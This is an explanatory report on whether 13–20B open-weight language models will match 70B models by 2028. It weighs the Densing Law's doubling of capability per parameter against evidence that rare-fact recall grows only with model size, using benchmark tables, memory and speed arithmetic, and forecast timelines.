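# Will 13–20B language models match today's 70B models by 2028?

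## What the forecast says and what would count as a match

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its size is usually given as its number of parameters, the values it learns in training; "15B" means 15 billion. The number of parameters a model needs to reach a given test score has fallen steeply. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2025* identifies the smallest model that scored above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. In 2022 it was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and by 2024 it was Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction.

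Some people extend this trend and project that by 2028 models with 13 to 20 billion parameters will do what 70-billion-parameter models do now. The projection concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Companies that offer models only through their own servers seldom publish parameter counts, so outsiders could not check the forecast for those models.

### Parameters, memory and speed

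Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then passes them through a stack of similar blocks. ByteByteGo's *Large Language Models vs Small Language Models* describes a stack of thirty or more. Each block calculates which earlier tokens matter for the next one and mixes that information through a wide layer of arithmetic. After the last block, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the stack again.

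Training has two phases. In pretraining, developers adjust the parameters until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, which covers everything after that, the model trains on examples of good answers and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for better ones. Many recent models also learn in this phase to write out their reasoning before they answer, and the tokens in that reasoning are called thinking tokens. Most comparisons in 2026 are between post-trained models, so a score reflects the quality of the post-training as well as the size of the model.

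A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model keeps most of its parameters in separate groups, the "experts", and a small router picks a few groups for each token. It therefore has two sizes, total and active. Developers often put both in the name, so "74B-A9B" means 74 billion total parameters and 9 billion active ones.

For a user, a model's size matters because it affects memory use and speed. Developers normally store each parameter as a 16-bit number, or two bytes, so a 15B model takes 30 GB and a 70B model takes 140 GB. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits cuts these to 7.5 GB and 35 GB. Actual files are somewhat larger because the common 4-bit formats keep some numbers at higher precision. The 15B model still fits on an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory, but the 70B model needs an expensive one.

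Speed depends on how much data the chip has to read, because it must fetch every active parameter from memory to produce each token. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a dense 70B model in 4-bit form requires reading about 40 GB per token. A top MacBook Pro of late 2024 could read 546 GB per second, which would allow fewer than 14 tokens per second in theory; the article reports 8 to 12 in practice. A dense 15B model in the same format would run four to five times as fast. A much larger sparse model can reach similar speeds, but it needs enough memory to hold all its parameters, including the inactive ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, produced 40 to 60 tokens per second on the same machine and filled 63 GB of memory.

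### Which 70B is "today's"?

In 2023 and 2024, it was easy to say which models "70B" meant. Meta released Llama 2 70B in July 2023, and SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes it as the first open model that approached the frontier. Llama 3 70B followed in April 2024, according to the timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came later. All four were dense, and for more than a year models like them were the strongest that a top-end laptop could run. These are the older 70B models, and many people who say "70B" still mean them.

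Labs have since largely stopped building dense 70B models. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks twelve open models in *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*, and eleven of them are mixture-of-experts models. The exception, Mistral Medium 3.5, has 128 billion parameters. Taken literally, "today's 70B" is the best open-weight model of roughly 60 to 80 billion total parameters. In late 2026 that model, the current 70B, is NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B. It has little competition, scoring 269 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time, against 227 and 225 for two Qwen models of about 80 billion parameters. It is also easier to match than its size suggests, since the dense Qwen3.8 27B scores 303 in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. A small model may overtake the current 70B partly because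 few labs now put their best work into models of that size.

The third target is a hypothetical dense 70B model trained with the best methods of late 2026. This best-recipe 70B would have the same careful data and post-training as the strongest small models, but several times the parameters. It is the right comparison for measuring how much size alone still improves results. Because no such model exists to test, researchers have to estimate its scores from how results rise with size among models trained the same way. The target stays fixed at 2026 methods, though, so a 15B model released in 2028 could benefit from up to two more years of improvements in training.

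### Two deadlines and the shrinkage they require

"By 2028" can mean by the start of 2028 or by the end of it. Those deadlines are about 13 and 25 months after early December 2026.

Going from 70 billion parameters to 20 billion is a 3.5-fold reduction, and going to 13 billion is a 5.4-fold reduction. One halving means that a new model reaches the same score with half the parameters. The number of halvings is the base-2 logarithm of the reduction, which is 1.8 for 20 billion parameters and 2.4 for 13 billion. Dividing the months available by the number of halvings gives how quickly each halving must happen for the forecast to come true.

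| Size of the small model | Reduction from 70B | Halvings | Months per halving, end of 2027 | Months per halving, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20B | 3.5 times | 1.8 | 7.2 | 13.8 |
| 15B | 4.7 times | 2.2 | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| 13B | 5.4 times | 2.4 | 5.4 | 10.3 |

The deadline matters more here than whether the model is 13B or 20B. At a pace of one halving every ten months, every size in the table would miss the earlier deadline and narrowly meet the later one.

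These figures apply to the best-recipe 70B, which starts from today's methods. They are also roughly right for the current 70B, assuming it already uses the best methods, because its 74 billion parameters make the reduction 3.7 to 5.7 times. The older 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, dates from December 2024, so labs will have had three years to match it by the end of 2027. Even a 13B model could match it by then if the number of parameters needed halved about every 15 months.

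### Three grades of match

The loosest test of a match is an equal score on a composite index, a single number that combines many benchmarks. A stricter test requires the small model to equal the large one in every category of task. The strictest requires equal results in actual use at the same cost.

The best-known composite is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 5.0 averages nine tests in four categories, with each category weighted at a quarter of the total.

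| Category | Tests and their share of the index | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% | Produce professional documents, operate business software, answer from long PDFs |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% | Change the code of real projects, complete tasks at a command line |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% | Carry out research workflows, solve research-level physics problems |
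| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% | Recall facts without guessing, answer expert questions from many fields |

Most of the tests give the percentage of tasks solved. AA-Briefcase gives an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. The machine-learning writer Raschka explains in *AA Intelligence Index* that the rating is converted by subtracting 500, dividing by 2,000, and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,500 thus counts as 50%.

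A model's total score can hide large differences between its abilities. Raschka's breakdown of Mistral Large 4 shows 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions, for a total of 26.0. Another model could reach 26.0 with the strengths and weaknesses reversed. How much a weakness lowers the total also depends on the weights. Only about 15% of the index depends directly on remembered facts, with 10% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% for the half of HLE-Diamond that tests knowledge. A small model with AA-Omniscience accuracy 20 percentage points lower would lose two index points for accuracy, and a modest lead in coding would make up for them. The tests are mostly in English, so the total is a poor guide to ability in other languages.

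A match therefore requires equality in every category, which is a stricter standard than an equal total score. The stricter standard changes the result for two much smaller models. MiniCPM5-2B, from the Chinese developer OpenBMB, has 2.6 billion parameters and scored 15 on the index in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated the larger Qwen3.5 4B at 14. On the total alone, the smaller model was ahead. In OpenBMB's own results by category, which eWeek's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests* reports, MiniCPM5-2B scored higher on all five tests of code reasoning and all three of tool use, but Qwen3.5 4B scored higher on all five tests of general knowledge and three of the four with very long inputs.

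Cost matters when judging a match because a model can score higher by using more computation. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, argue that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models, so scores alone may distort what a dollar buys. Since June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) has reported cost, time and tokens per task beside the index, dividing the totals for the whole set of tests by the number of tasks. On these measures, a smaller model can use more resources than a larger one. In August, Artificial Analysis reported in *NVIDIA has just released the first Nemotron 3.5 model* (2026) that the dense Qwen3.6 27B took about 7.3 minutes per task, while gpt-oss-120b, with more than four times the parameters, took about 3.4. The Qwen model's extra time did come with a higher score.

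How hard this grade is to meet depends on which 70B model the small model has to match. Computation per token rises roughly in proportion to active parameters, so a dense 15B model could generate 4.7 times as many tokens as an older 70B before it used more computation. The current 70B has 9 billion active parameters. To use no more computation than that, the same 15B model would have to finish in about 60% as many tokens, and its only sure advantage would be using less memory. A sparse model of the same total size would avoid this problem. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, which Artificial Analysis (2026) tested in early December, counts as a 13–20B model but has only 2.5 billion active parameters.

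### Why scores from different versions do not compare

Artificial Analysis replaces tests in its Intelligence Index once the leading models come close to full marks, because their scores no longer show which model is better. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, dropped three tests. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that the best model had reached almost 97% on one of them, a set of competition mathematics problems. In June the company removed a test of instruction-following and gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. In September it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the leading models were close to full marks on that too (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5.0 followed on October 27, with harder tests and a larger number of private ones.

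Each change moves the scores of models that have not changed. Early in June, Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b 33.3 points, but by August the same model had 24. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 31.6 billion parameters, scored 24 on its release in August and scores 6 in Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning*, which uses the new tests. No fixed conversion can correct for this, because the scores do not all move by the same amount. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5.0, the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12.

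Forecasts that extrapolate an index score have this problem. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* found that the best model for a 128 GB laptop had risen from 10 to 47 points in two years, and projected about 75 by May 2027. The article warned that the index might change before then. The index changed five weeks later, and the leading model of any size initially scored 58 under version 5.0.

The Progress Index is an attempt at a more durable scale. It uses item response theory, a technique from exam design that estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a simple version, which the research group Epoch AI applies in its own Capabilities Index. A model's score on a benchmark rises roughly in line with its capability, from 0% where the benchmark is too hard for it to 100% where it is too easy. If enough models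 have been run on both an old test and a new one, their results link the two tests, so a model from 2024 can be placed on the same scale as one from 2026 even if the two were never run on the same test. However, each model still gets a single number, which hides that it may be stronger at some tasks than others. The safest and simplest check in 2028 is to run the 13–20B model and the chosen 70B on the same version of the same tests.

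Even with the terms fixed, people disagree about the outcome. Those who think the forecast will probably come true expect the Densing Law to hold for long enough. This is an observed trend in which the number of parameters needed for a given score halves every few months. Others expect 13–20B models to catch up in skills such as reasoning and coding but not in factual knowledge, because storing facts takes parameters. Sceptics question the trend itself and think benchmark scores overstate how much small models have improved in ordinary use.

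## The case for yes: capability per parameter keeps doubling

People who expect the required 1.8 to 2.4 halvings by 2028 rely mainly on the Densing Law. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company ModelBest proposed it in December 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a revised version of their paper in November 2025. According to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, the highest capability density among open-weight models doubled about every 3.5 months from February 2023 to April 2025.

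A model's capability density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the model's actual parameter count. Each time the highest density doubles, the number of parameters needed for a given score halves.

### How to calculate a density

To measure how efficiently a model uses its parameters, Xiao's team converted test scores into parameter counts. Scores alone cannot show this, because ten extra points may take twice the parameters on one test and twenty times as many on another. The conversion starts with a family of small reference models, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, all trained with the same recipe and defined to have a density of 1.

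The team measured each reference model's loss on the test questions. Loss is low when a model gives the correct text a high probability. It falls as models grow and as they train on more text, and the team fitted that fall with a standard formula:

L = aN⁻ᵅ + bD⁻ᵝ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, α and β are fitted constants. More parameters shrink the N term and more data shrinks the D term, both with diminishing returns. If α were 0.3, halving the N term would take about ten times as many parameters.

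The next step turns loss into a score. A model with high loss does little better than guessing, and one with very low loss gets nearly everything right. In between, the score climbs along an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

S = d + c / (1 + exp(γ(L − ℓ)))

S is the score, d is the floor, d + c is the ceiling, ℓ is the loss at the middle of the climb and γ sets how steep the climb is. For this step the team used its own MiniCPM-3 models, including partly trained versions. It fitted the curve on models below 4 billion parameters, then used it to predict the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters. The predictions were close, which matters because the method has to work for models much larger than the reference models.

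To rate a new model, the team runs both formulas backwards. The sigmoid converts the model's score into the loss that a reference model would need. The loss formula, with the amount of training data held at a fixed value D₀, converts that loss into an effective parameter size, Nₑ:

Nₑ = (a / (L − bD₀⁻ᵝ))^(1/α)

The density ρ is then Nₑ / N. MiniCPM-3-4B, for instance, has 4 billion parameters and a density of about 3, so a reference model would need about 12 billion parameters to match it. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1. At that density, a reference model would need fewer than 0.7 billion parameters to match a 7-billion-parameter model.

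Because D₀ is fixed, training a model on more text than the reference models used raises its density. Density thus measures everything that makes a model better for its size, including longer, more expensive training. The team attributes much of the increase since 2023 to larger and cleaner training sets.

### The two fits

The Densing Law describes the best models at each date rather than the average ones. In the 2024 version, the team plotted 29 open-weight models by release date and density and fitted a line along the upper edge:

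ln ρₘₐₓ = At + B

Time t is in days since the release of the first Llama. The slope A is about 0.007, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.007, or 99 days (3.3 months). The fit is close, with an R² of about 0.93, where 1 would mean every point lay on the line. Drafts of the paper differ slightly, and one gives 95 days and an R² of 0.91.

A rough check from the end points gives the same answer. Density rose from below 0.1 in February 2023 to about 3 for Google's Gemma 2 9B in June 2024. That is at least 4.9 doublings in 16 months, or a doubling time of at most 3.3 months.

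The journal version extended the sample to 51 models and the period to April 2025, and the doubling time lengthened only slightly, to 3.5 months. A trend fitted to a short period often breaks when more data arrive, so a change of about 6% counts in the law's favour. Osman (2026) notes in *The Desktop Frontier*, a conference talk with an accompanying article, that the larger study still used base models and five benchmarks: MMLU, BBH (reasoning puzzles), MATH (competition problems), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programming tasks).

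Xiao's team tested base models because post-training examples can resemble the test questions and inflate the scores. The measured pace therefore excludes gains from better post-training and from thinking tokens. Any further gains of that kind by 2028 would help a small model on top of the growth in density.

The team also used MMLU alone to extend the analysis back to GPT-3. Density on that test doubled about every 4.7 months before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and about every 3.1 months afterwards. The team attributes the faster pace to rising investment and the spread of good open-weight models, which let groups with modest computing budgets do useful research on small models.

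Capability per parameter is unlikely to double at the same pace for every ability. Four of the five benchmarks in the main fit test reasoning, mathematics or programming, and only MMLU leans heavily on knowledge. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best score that models of a given size can reach at a given date. By the latest period in its data, 13B models could reach about 94% on the hardest level of MATH, close to the best models of any size, but they remained well below larger models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

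### The same pace in other data

The Densing Law depends on a chain of fitted curves, but simpler counts give similar rates. Stanford HAI reports a 142-fold drop in the parameter count of the smallest model scoring above 60% on MMLU, from PaLM in April 2022 to Phi-3-mini in April 2024. That is 7.1 halvings, or one every 3.4 months. This rate is probably an overestimate, because a lab trying in 2022 to build the smallest possible model with that score could have used far fewer than PaLM's 540 billion parameters.

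Epoch AI's table of scores allows a similar check on harder tests and later models. It covers open-weight models up to August 2025 that fit on a single gaming graphics card. Across three of them, each successive model has about half the parameters of the one before and scores higher on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Release | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
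| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 33B | 47% | 70% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 15B | 57.5% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | May 2025 | 8B | 61% | 74% |

The parameter count fell fourfold in a little over eight months, halving every 4.2 months, and the forecast requires about the same reduction. But part of the gain comes from extra computation, because the 8B model writes out long reasoning before it answers and Qwen2.5 32B does not. Epoch AI also cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, which would make the gap in real use larger than the scores suggest.

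The evidence for 2026 is looser. Osman compares two Alibaba models released within two or three months of each other, the mixture-of-experts Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and the dense Qwen3.6 27B. The smaller model has 14.7 times fewer total parameters and did better on selected coding tests, but the larger one kept its lead on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. The reduction is less dramatic than it looks, because the larger model uses only 17 billion parameters for each token, while the smaller one uses all 27 billion. Still, users limited by memory gained a model that runs on a single graphics card and rivals one that needs a server, at least for some coding work.

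### From a doubling time to a date

The extrapolation is short. Suppose that the best methods of late 2026 give a density of ρ. The best-recipe 70B then has an effective size of 70ρ billion parameters. If the highest density doubles every T months, a 15B model released t months later has an effective size of 15ρ × 2^(t/T) billion. The two are equal when

t = T × log₂(70/15)

The density ρ has dropped out, so the forecast doesn't depend on whether today's best density is 10 or 100, or on whether the reference models were well chosen, as long as the growth rate is right.

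The calculation assumes that fully trained models made by the same process have equal density at 15 billion and 70 billion parameters. Xiao's team adopted this as its core hypothesis for models of any size, but in practice large models are often less dense. Llama 3.1 405B was among the strongest open models of 2024 but not among the densest, which the team attributes to the cost of training such a large model thoroughly. If the same is true to a lesser degree at 70 billion, a real 70B model would be easier to match than the calculation implies.

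At 3.5 months per doubling, a 20B model would match the best-recipe 70B in 6.3 months, a 15B model in 7.8 months and a 13B model in 8.5 months. With a start in early December 2026, all three would do so between mid-June and late August 2027, well before either deadline. The next table covers slower paces.

| Doubling time | Basis | 20B model matches | 13B model matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | Journal fit | June 2027 | August 2027 |
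| 4.7 months | Pace on MMLU before ChatGPT | August 2027 | November 2027 |
| 7 months | Half the fitted pace | December 2027 | May 2028 |
| 10.5 months | A third of the fitted pace | July 2028 | January 2029 |
| 14 months | A quarter of the fitted pace | January 2029 | October 2029 |

The measured doubling time is shorter than the limits of 5.4 to 7.2 months for the end of 2027 and 10.3 to 13.8 months for the end of 2028. If progress slowed to about a third of the measured pace, a 13B model would still match today's 70B models by the end of 2028, and a 20B model could do so at about a quarter of the measured pace.

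### Why the margin matters more than the law

The forecast can hold even if the exponential trend slows. At the fitted pace, capability per parameter doubled 7.4 times between February 2023 and April 2025. That period lasted 26 months, about as long as the time left until the end of 2028, and the forecast needs at most 2.4 doublings. Even if the true doubling time were five or six months, which would be a substantial correction to the law, there would still be enough time for those doublings by the end of 2028.

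Because only a few doublings are needed, a gradual slowdown would also matter less. If the next three doublings took 3.5, 7 and 14 months, growth would soon be almost flat, yet a 20B model would still match the 70B after about nine months and a 13B model after sixteen and a half, in April 2028. Even if density stopped growing for sixteen months and then resumed its old rate, a 13B model would match the 70B by the end of 2028.

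A 13B model would miss the end-of-2027 deadline if the pace fell below about two thirds of the fitted one, which is an ordinary amount of slowing for a trend that relied partly on ever larger training sets. The fit also ends in April 2025, 20 months before the forecast starts, and the current pace could already be slower. A confident yes is therefore much easier to defend for the later deadline than for the end of 2027, particularly for models near 13B.

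The margin allows for slower growth in density, but not for an ability in which density does not grow at all. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, accepts the law for reasoning and other skills but finds no such trend in how many rare facts a model of a given size can recall.

The 70B forecast demands much less than others in circulation, such as Osman's own. In mid-2026 Osman predicted that within about 18 months, one graphics card with 32 GB of memory would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, and called the estimate conservative. At 4 bits per parameter, 32 GB holds at most 64 billion parameters, so the prediction requires at least an 11.6-fold reduction, or one halving about every five months. At that pace a 20B model would match the best-recipe 70B in September 2027 and a 13B model would in December. Osman's prediction doesn't independently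 support the 70B forecast, because it is based on the Densing Law, and the article that accompanies the talk says that the law sets no schedule for future models. It does show that people who plan hardware purchases around the trend already assume some slowing.

### Reasons to expect more doublings

Xiao's team gives a mostly economic reason for the trend to continue. A company trains a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it, and a model with half the parameters costs roughly half as much to run. The more people use language models, the more a company saves by making them smaller.

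Falling prices suggest how strong that pressure has been. Tsinghua University reports that a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 at the end of 2022 and about 7.5 cents by August 2024. The price halved roughly every two and a half months, faster than the number of parameters needed for a given capability. Cheaper hardware, better software for running models and competition between sellers explain some of the drop, so the price data cannot confirm how fast capability per parameter grew. But they do mean that developers had customers for every gain in efficiency.

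Xiao's team attributed those gains to model architecture, training algorithms and data. Having several sources helps the case for yes, because the trend can continue even if one stops producing gains. Compressing a finished large model has been less dependable, since most of the compressed models the team examined had lower densities than their originals. Going beyond what the fit shows, the team expected the law to hold for a considerable time and thought density might grow even faster once AI systems could do the research themselves.

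### Why the laptop series measures something else

Supporters also often cite a more tangible kind of progress, in the models a laptop can run. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose memory stayed at 128 GB throughout. It compares the models by their scores on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

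| Date | Model | Total parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen2.5 72B | 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284B | 47 |

The score rose 4.7-fold in 24 months, which the article describes as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. Doubling the score is not necessarily equivalent to halving the parameters needed. If it were, parameters would have been halving at a third of the Densing Law's rate of once every 3.5 months. A 20B model would then match the best-recipe 70B in July 2028, and a 13B model only in February 2029, after both deadlines.

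But the series holds the laptop's memory constant while the number of parameters rises from 70 billion to 284 billion, so it does not show how many parameters a fixed score requires. The first model, Llama 3 70B, takes up about 40 GB in 4-bit form and left most of the memory unused. DeepSeek V4 Flash takes up 80.8 GB, and fits only because a volunteer rounded most of its parameters to about 2 bits. The improvement therefore combines better training with a sparse design, harsher rounding and fuller use of the laptop's memory.

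The unit is also a problem, because an index score has no natural zero and its ratios depend on which tests it includes. If Artificial Analysis added enough easy questions to raise every model by 30 points, the same two models would score 40 and 77, and two years of progress would amount to less than one doubling. yaroslavvb (2026) notes in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the slightly later version 4.1 uses hard, recent benchmarks, so models from 2023 get very low scores and their order near the bottom is noisy. The laptop series has a similar weakness, because its growth rate depends heavily on a starting score of only 10. It also dips from 16 to 14 in March 2025, although Qwen2.5 72B was still available and should have kept its place under the article's own rule.

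Converting a gain in score into a reduction in parameters requires knowing how much the score rises when a model's size doubles and nothing else changes. If each doubling added 10 points, the 37-point gain would equal 3.7 doublings, or a factor of 13 in parameters. If each added 5 points, it would equal 7.4 doublings, or a factor of about 170. The Densing Law uses reference models to make this conversion, but the laptop series has no such models.

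Qwen3.6 27B, which narrowly missed first place in the series, is better evidence for the forecast. It scored 46 in April 2026, one point below DeepSeek V4 Flash, and takes up 15 GB in 4-bit form. The scores come from full-precision versions running on servers. The article estimates that 4-bit rounding lowers a dense model's score by 1 to 3 points and that the harsher rounding of DeepSeek V4 Flash lowers its score slightly more, so the two may score the same on the laptop. Qwen2.5 72B, with 2.7 times as many parameters as Qwen3.6 27B, had scored 16 on the same version of the index. This comparison cannot give a halving time either, because the newer model far exceeded the older one's score rather than matching it.

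## The case for a split result: skills shrink, stored facts do not

The Densing Law comes mainly from tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, accepts that those skills fit into fewer and fewer parameters but argues that facts do not. If so, the 13–20B models of 2028 may solve problems as well as today's 70B models but know fewer obscure facts. The relevant measure is rare-fact recall, the share of questions about obscure facts that a model answers from memory. Li published the argument and a test of it in April 2026, then revised both in July after two readers found errors.

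### Why a fact takes up room

One procedure can cover any number of cases, so a model that has learned to multiply does not need to store the product of every pair of numbers. Better training may also give it a more compact way to multiply. An arbitrary fact cannot be worked out by reasoning, so a model has to store it or guess. Li's example is that Hackergame, a yearly hacking contest at a Chinese university, began in 2014.

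The storage a fact needs depends on how many answers are plausible. Picking one year out of the 500 or so since 1500 takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Background knowledge can reduce this. For example, a hacking contest can hardly have started before 1980, which leaves about 45 possible years, or 5.5 bits. The model still has to store those bits in its parameters.

The argument has a gap, because better training can make room for more facts in a model of the same size. Li divides a model's parameters into shares for facts, procedures and language, and such training can shrink the last two. To match a 70B model, a 20B model would need 3.5 times as much room for facts as it has now, which is possible only if facts occupy less than 29% of its parameters today. A 13B model would need 5.4 times as much, so its limit is 19%. Li does not estimate the shares, so only measurements of recall can show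 how much better training helps.

### How much fits in 15 billion parameters

In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) measured the storage limit in controlled experiments. They represented each fact as a triple, such as "USA, capital, Washington D.C.", and estimated that models could hold at most about 2 bits of such knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter was stored as an 8-bit number. Morris and colleagues (2025) used a different method and arrived at about 3.6 bits. Multiplying either figure by the number of parameters gives a model's total capacity.

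| Model size | Capacity at 2 bits per parameter | Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 13B | 26 billion bits (3.3 GB) | 47 billion bits (5.9 GB) |
| 15B | 30 billion bits (3.8 GB) | 54 billion bits (6.8 GB) |
| 20B | 40 billion bits (5 GB) | 72 billion bits (9 GB) |
| 70B | 140 billion bits (17.5 GB) | 252 billion bits (31.5 GB) |

Whichever estimate is right, a 70B model filled to capacity holds 4.7 times as much as a 15B model filled to capacity. To match a 70B model that stores 2 bits per parameter, or 140 billion bits in total, a 15B model would have to store 9.3 bits per parameter. That is impossible in the 4-bit format usually used on laptops, because the whole 15B file contains only about 60 billion bits.

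But these are ceilings, and real models may be far below them. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a 7B model can store more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A 15B model could store twice as much, yet models of about that size miss most of Li's questions about small towns and minor museums. Training is a likely reason, because a model usually has to see a fact many times before it can reproduce it. Lu and colleagues (2024) estimated that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes over the data.

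A developer could therefore train a 15B model to recall one body of facts, such as a medical reference work, as well as any 70B model. The capacity limit matters for general knowledge, where the small model would have to match the large one on every subject at once.

### Why recall rises with the logarithm of size

Capacity grows in proportion to a model's size, but scores on factual questions grow much more slowly, because most facts are rare. Suppose that the second most common fact appears half as often in the training text as the most common one, the third appears a third as often, and so on. This pattern is known as Zipf's law. A model that has stored the K most common facts then covers a share of all mentions proportional to

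1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K ≈ ln K + 0.58

If K grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the share grows with the logarithm of the parameter count. Each tenfold increase in model size therefore adds the same number of percentage points, even though it requires storing ten times as many facts as the previous increase.

### The test

Li's test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones. A language model cannot write questions about facts it has not stored, so Li took the harder ones from Wikidata and from databases of computer science publications.

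Six reference models, from a 0.5B model up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, define the tiers. A question belongs to the third tier, for instance, if the third-smallest model (32B) answers it correctly and the next smaller one (7.6B) does not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six answered correctly. The table gives an example from each tier and the percentage of its questions that each of three models answered correctly.

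| Tier | Example | Phi-4 (15B) | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| 3 | Year of the Battle of Hastings | 62 | 81 | 84 |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 26 | 49 | 71 |
| 5 | Founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine | 10 | 14 | 30 |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 5 | 2 | 10 |
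| 7 | Country of the mountain Tadekho Hill | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Average | | 43 | 50 | 57 |

The models barely differ on common knowledge, and all of them fail on the most obscure questions. Nearly all of the difference is in the third, fourth and fifth tiers, so an average over all seven understates the gap that a user with moderately specialised questions would notice. On the fourth tier, Llama 3.3 70B answered 71% of questions correctly and Phi-4 answered 26%.

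Li fitted a line to the average scores of 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.242 + 0.159 log₁₀ N

A is the score as a fraction and N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points, and each doubling adds 4.8. The line fits closely (R² = 0.910) and predicts 43% for a 15B model and 54% for a 70B model.

That close fit is partly due to the test's design. Li sorted the questions by which models could answer them, and dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller reference model answered them correctly and a larger one didn't. This favours questions that larger models are more likely to get right.

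*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) provides separate evidence that larger models memorise more. Nikolić gave models fragments of widely copied texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and recorded how often they predicted the next word correctly. Combined over many texts and fragment lengths, the results tracked the size of 19 dense models with an R² of 0.95. Because the test used famous texts rather than rare facts, it supports the general link between memory and size but not Li's particular numbers. It also does not test whether newer models memorise more per parameter.

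### Has recall per parameter improved?

To answer that, Li added release dates to the calculation for 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026:

A = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ t

Here t is the release date in months, and β₂ is the monthly gain in score for models of equal size. The size coefficient β₁ was 0.149 before Li added the dates. If recall followed the Densing Law, 3.5 months would raise the score as much as doubling the size, so β₂ would be 0.149 × log₁₀ 2 / 3.5, or +0.0129. The fitted value was +0.0013, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033. Models of a given size therefore gained about 0.13 percentage points a month, a tenth of the rate the Densing Law implies, and the true gain could be zero.

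Li ran the same calculation on scores that developers had published for four well-known benchmarks.

| Test | Content | Number of models | Monthly gain at equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science problems | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic questions | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | Academic questions | 30 | 0.58 points |
| Li's test | Facts, from common to very obscure | 93 | 0.09 points |
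| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 points |

Models of equal size have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. SimpleQA is a useful check because OpenAI designed it, so its flat trend cannot come from the way Li chose questions, though ten models are a small sample.

Recall may have improved somewhat. Very small models get few questions right regardless of when they were released, and when Li left out the six models below 1 billion parameters, the monthly gain rose to 0.20 points. But accounting for which models wrote out their reasoning before answering cut the gain to 0.08 points.

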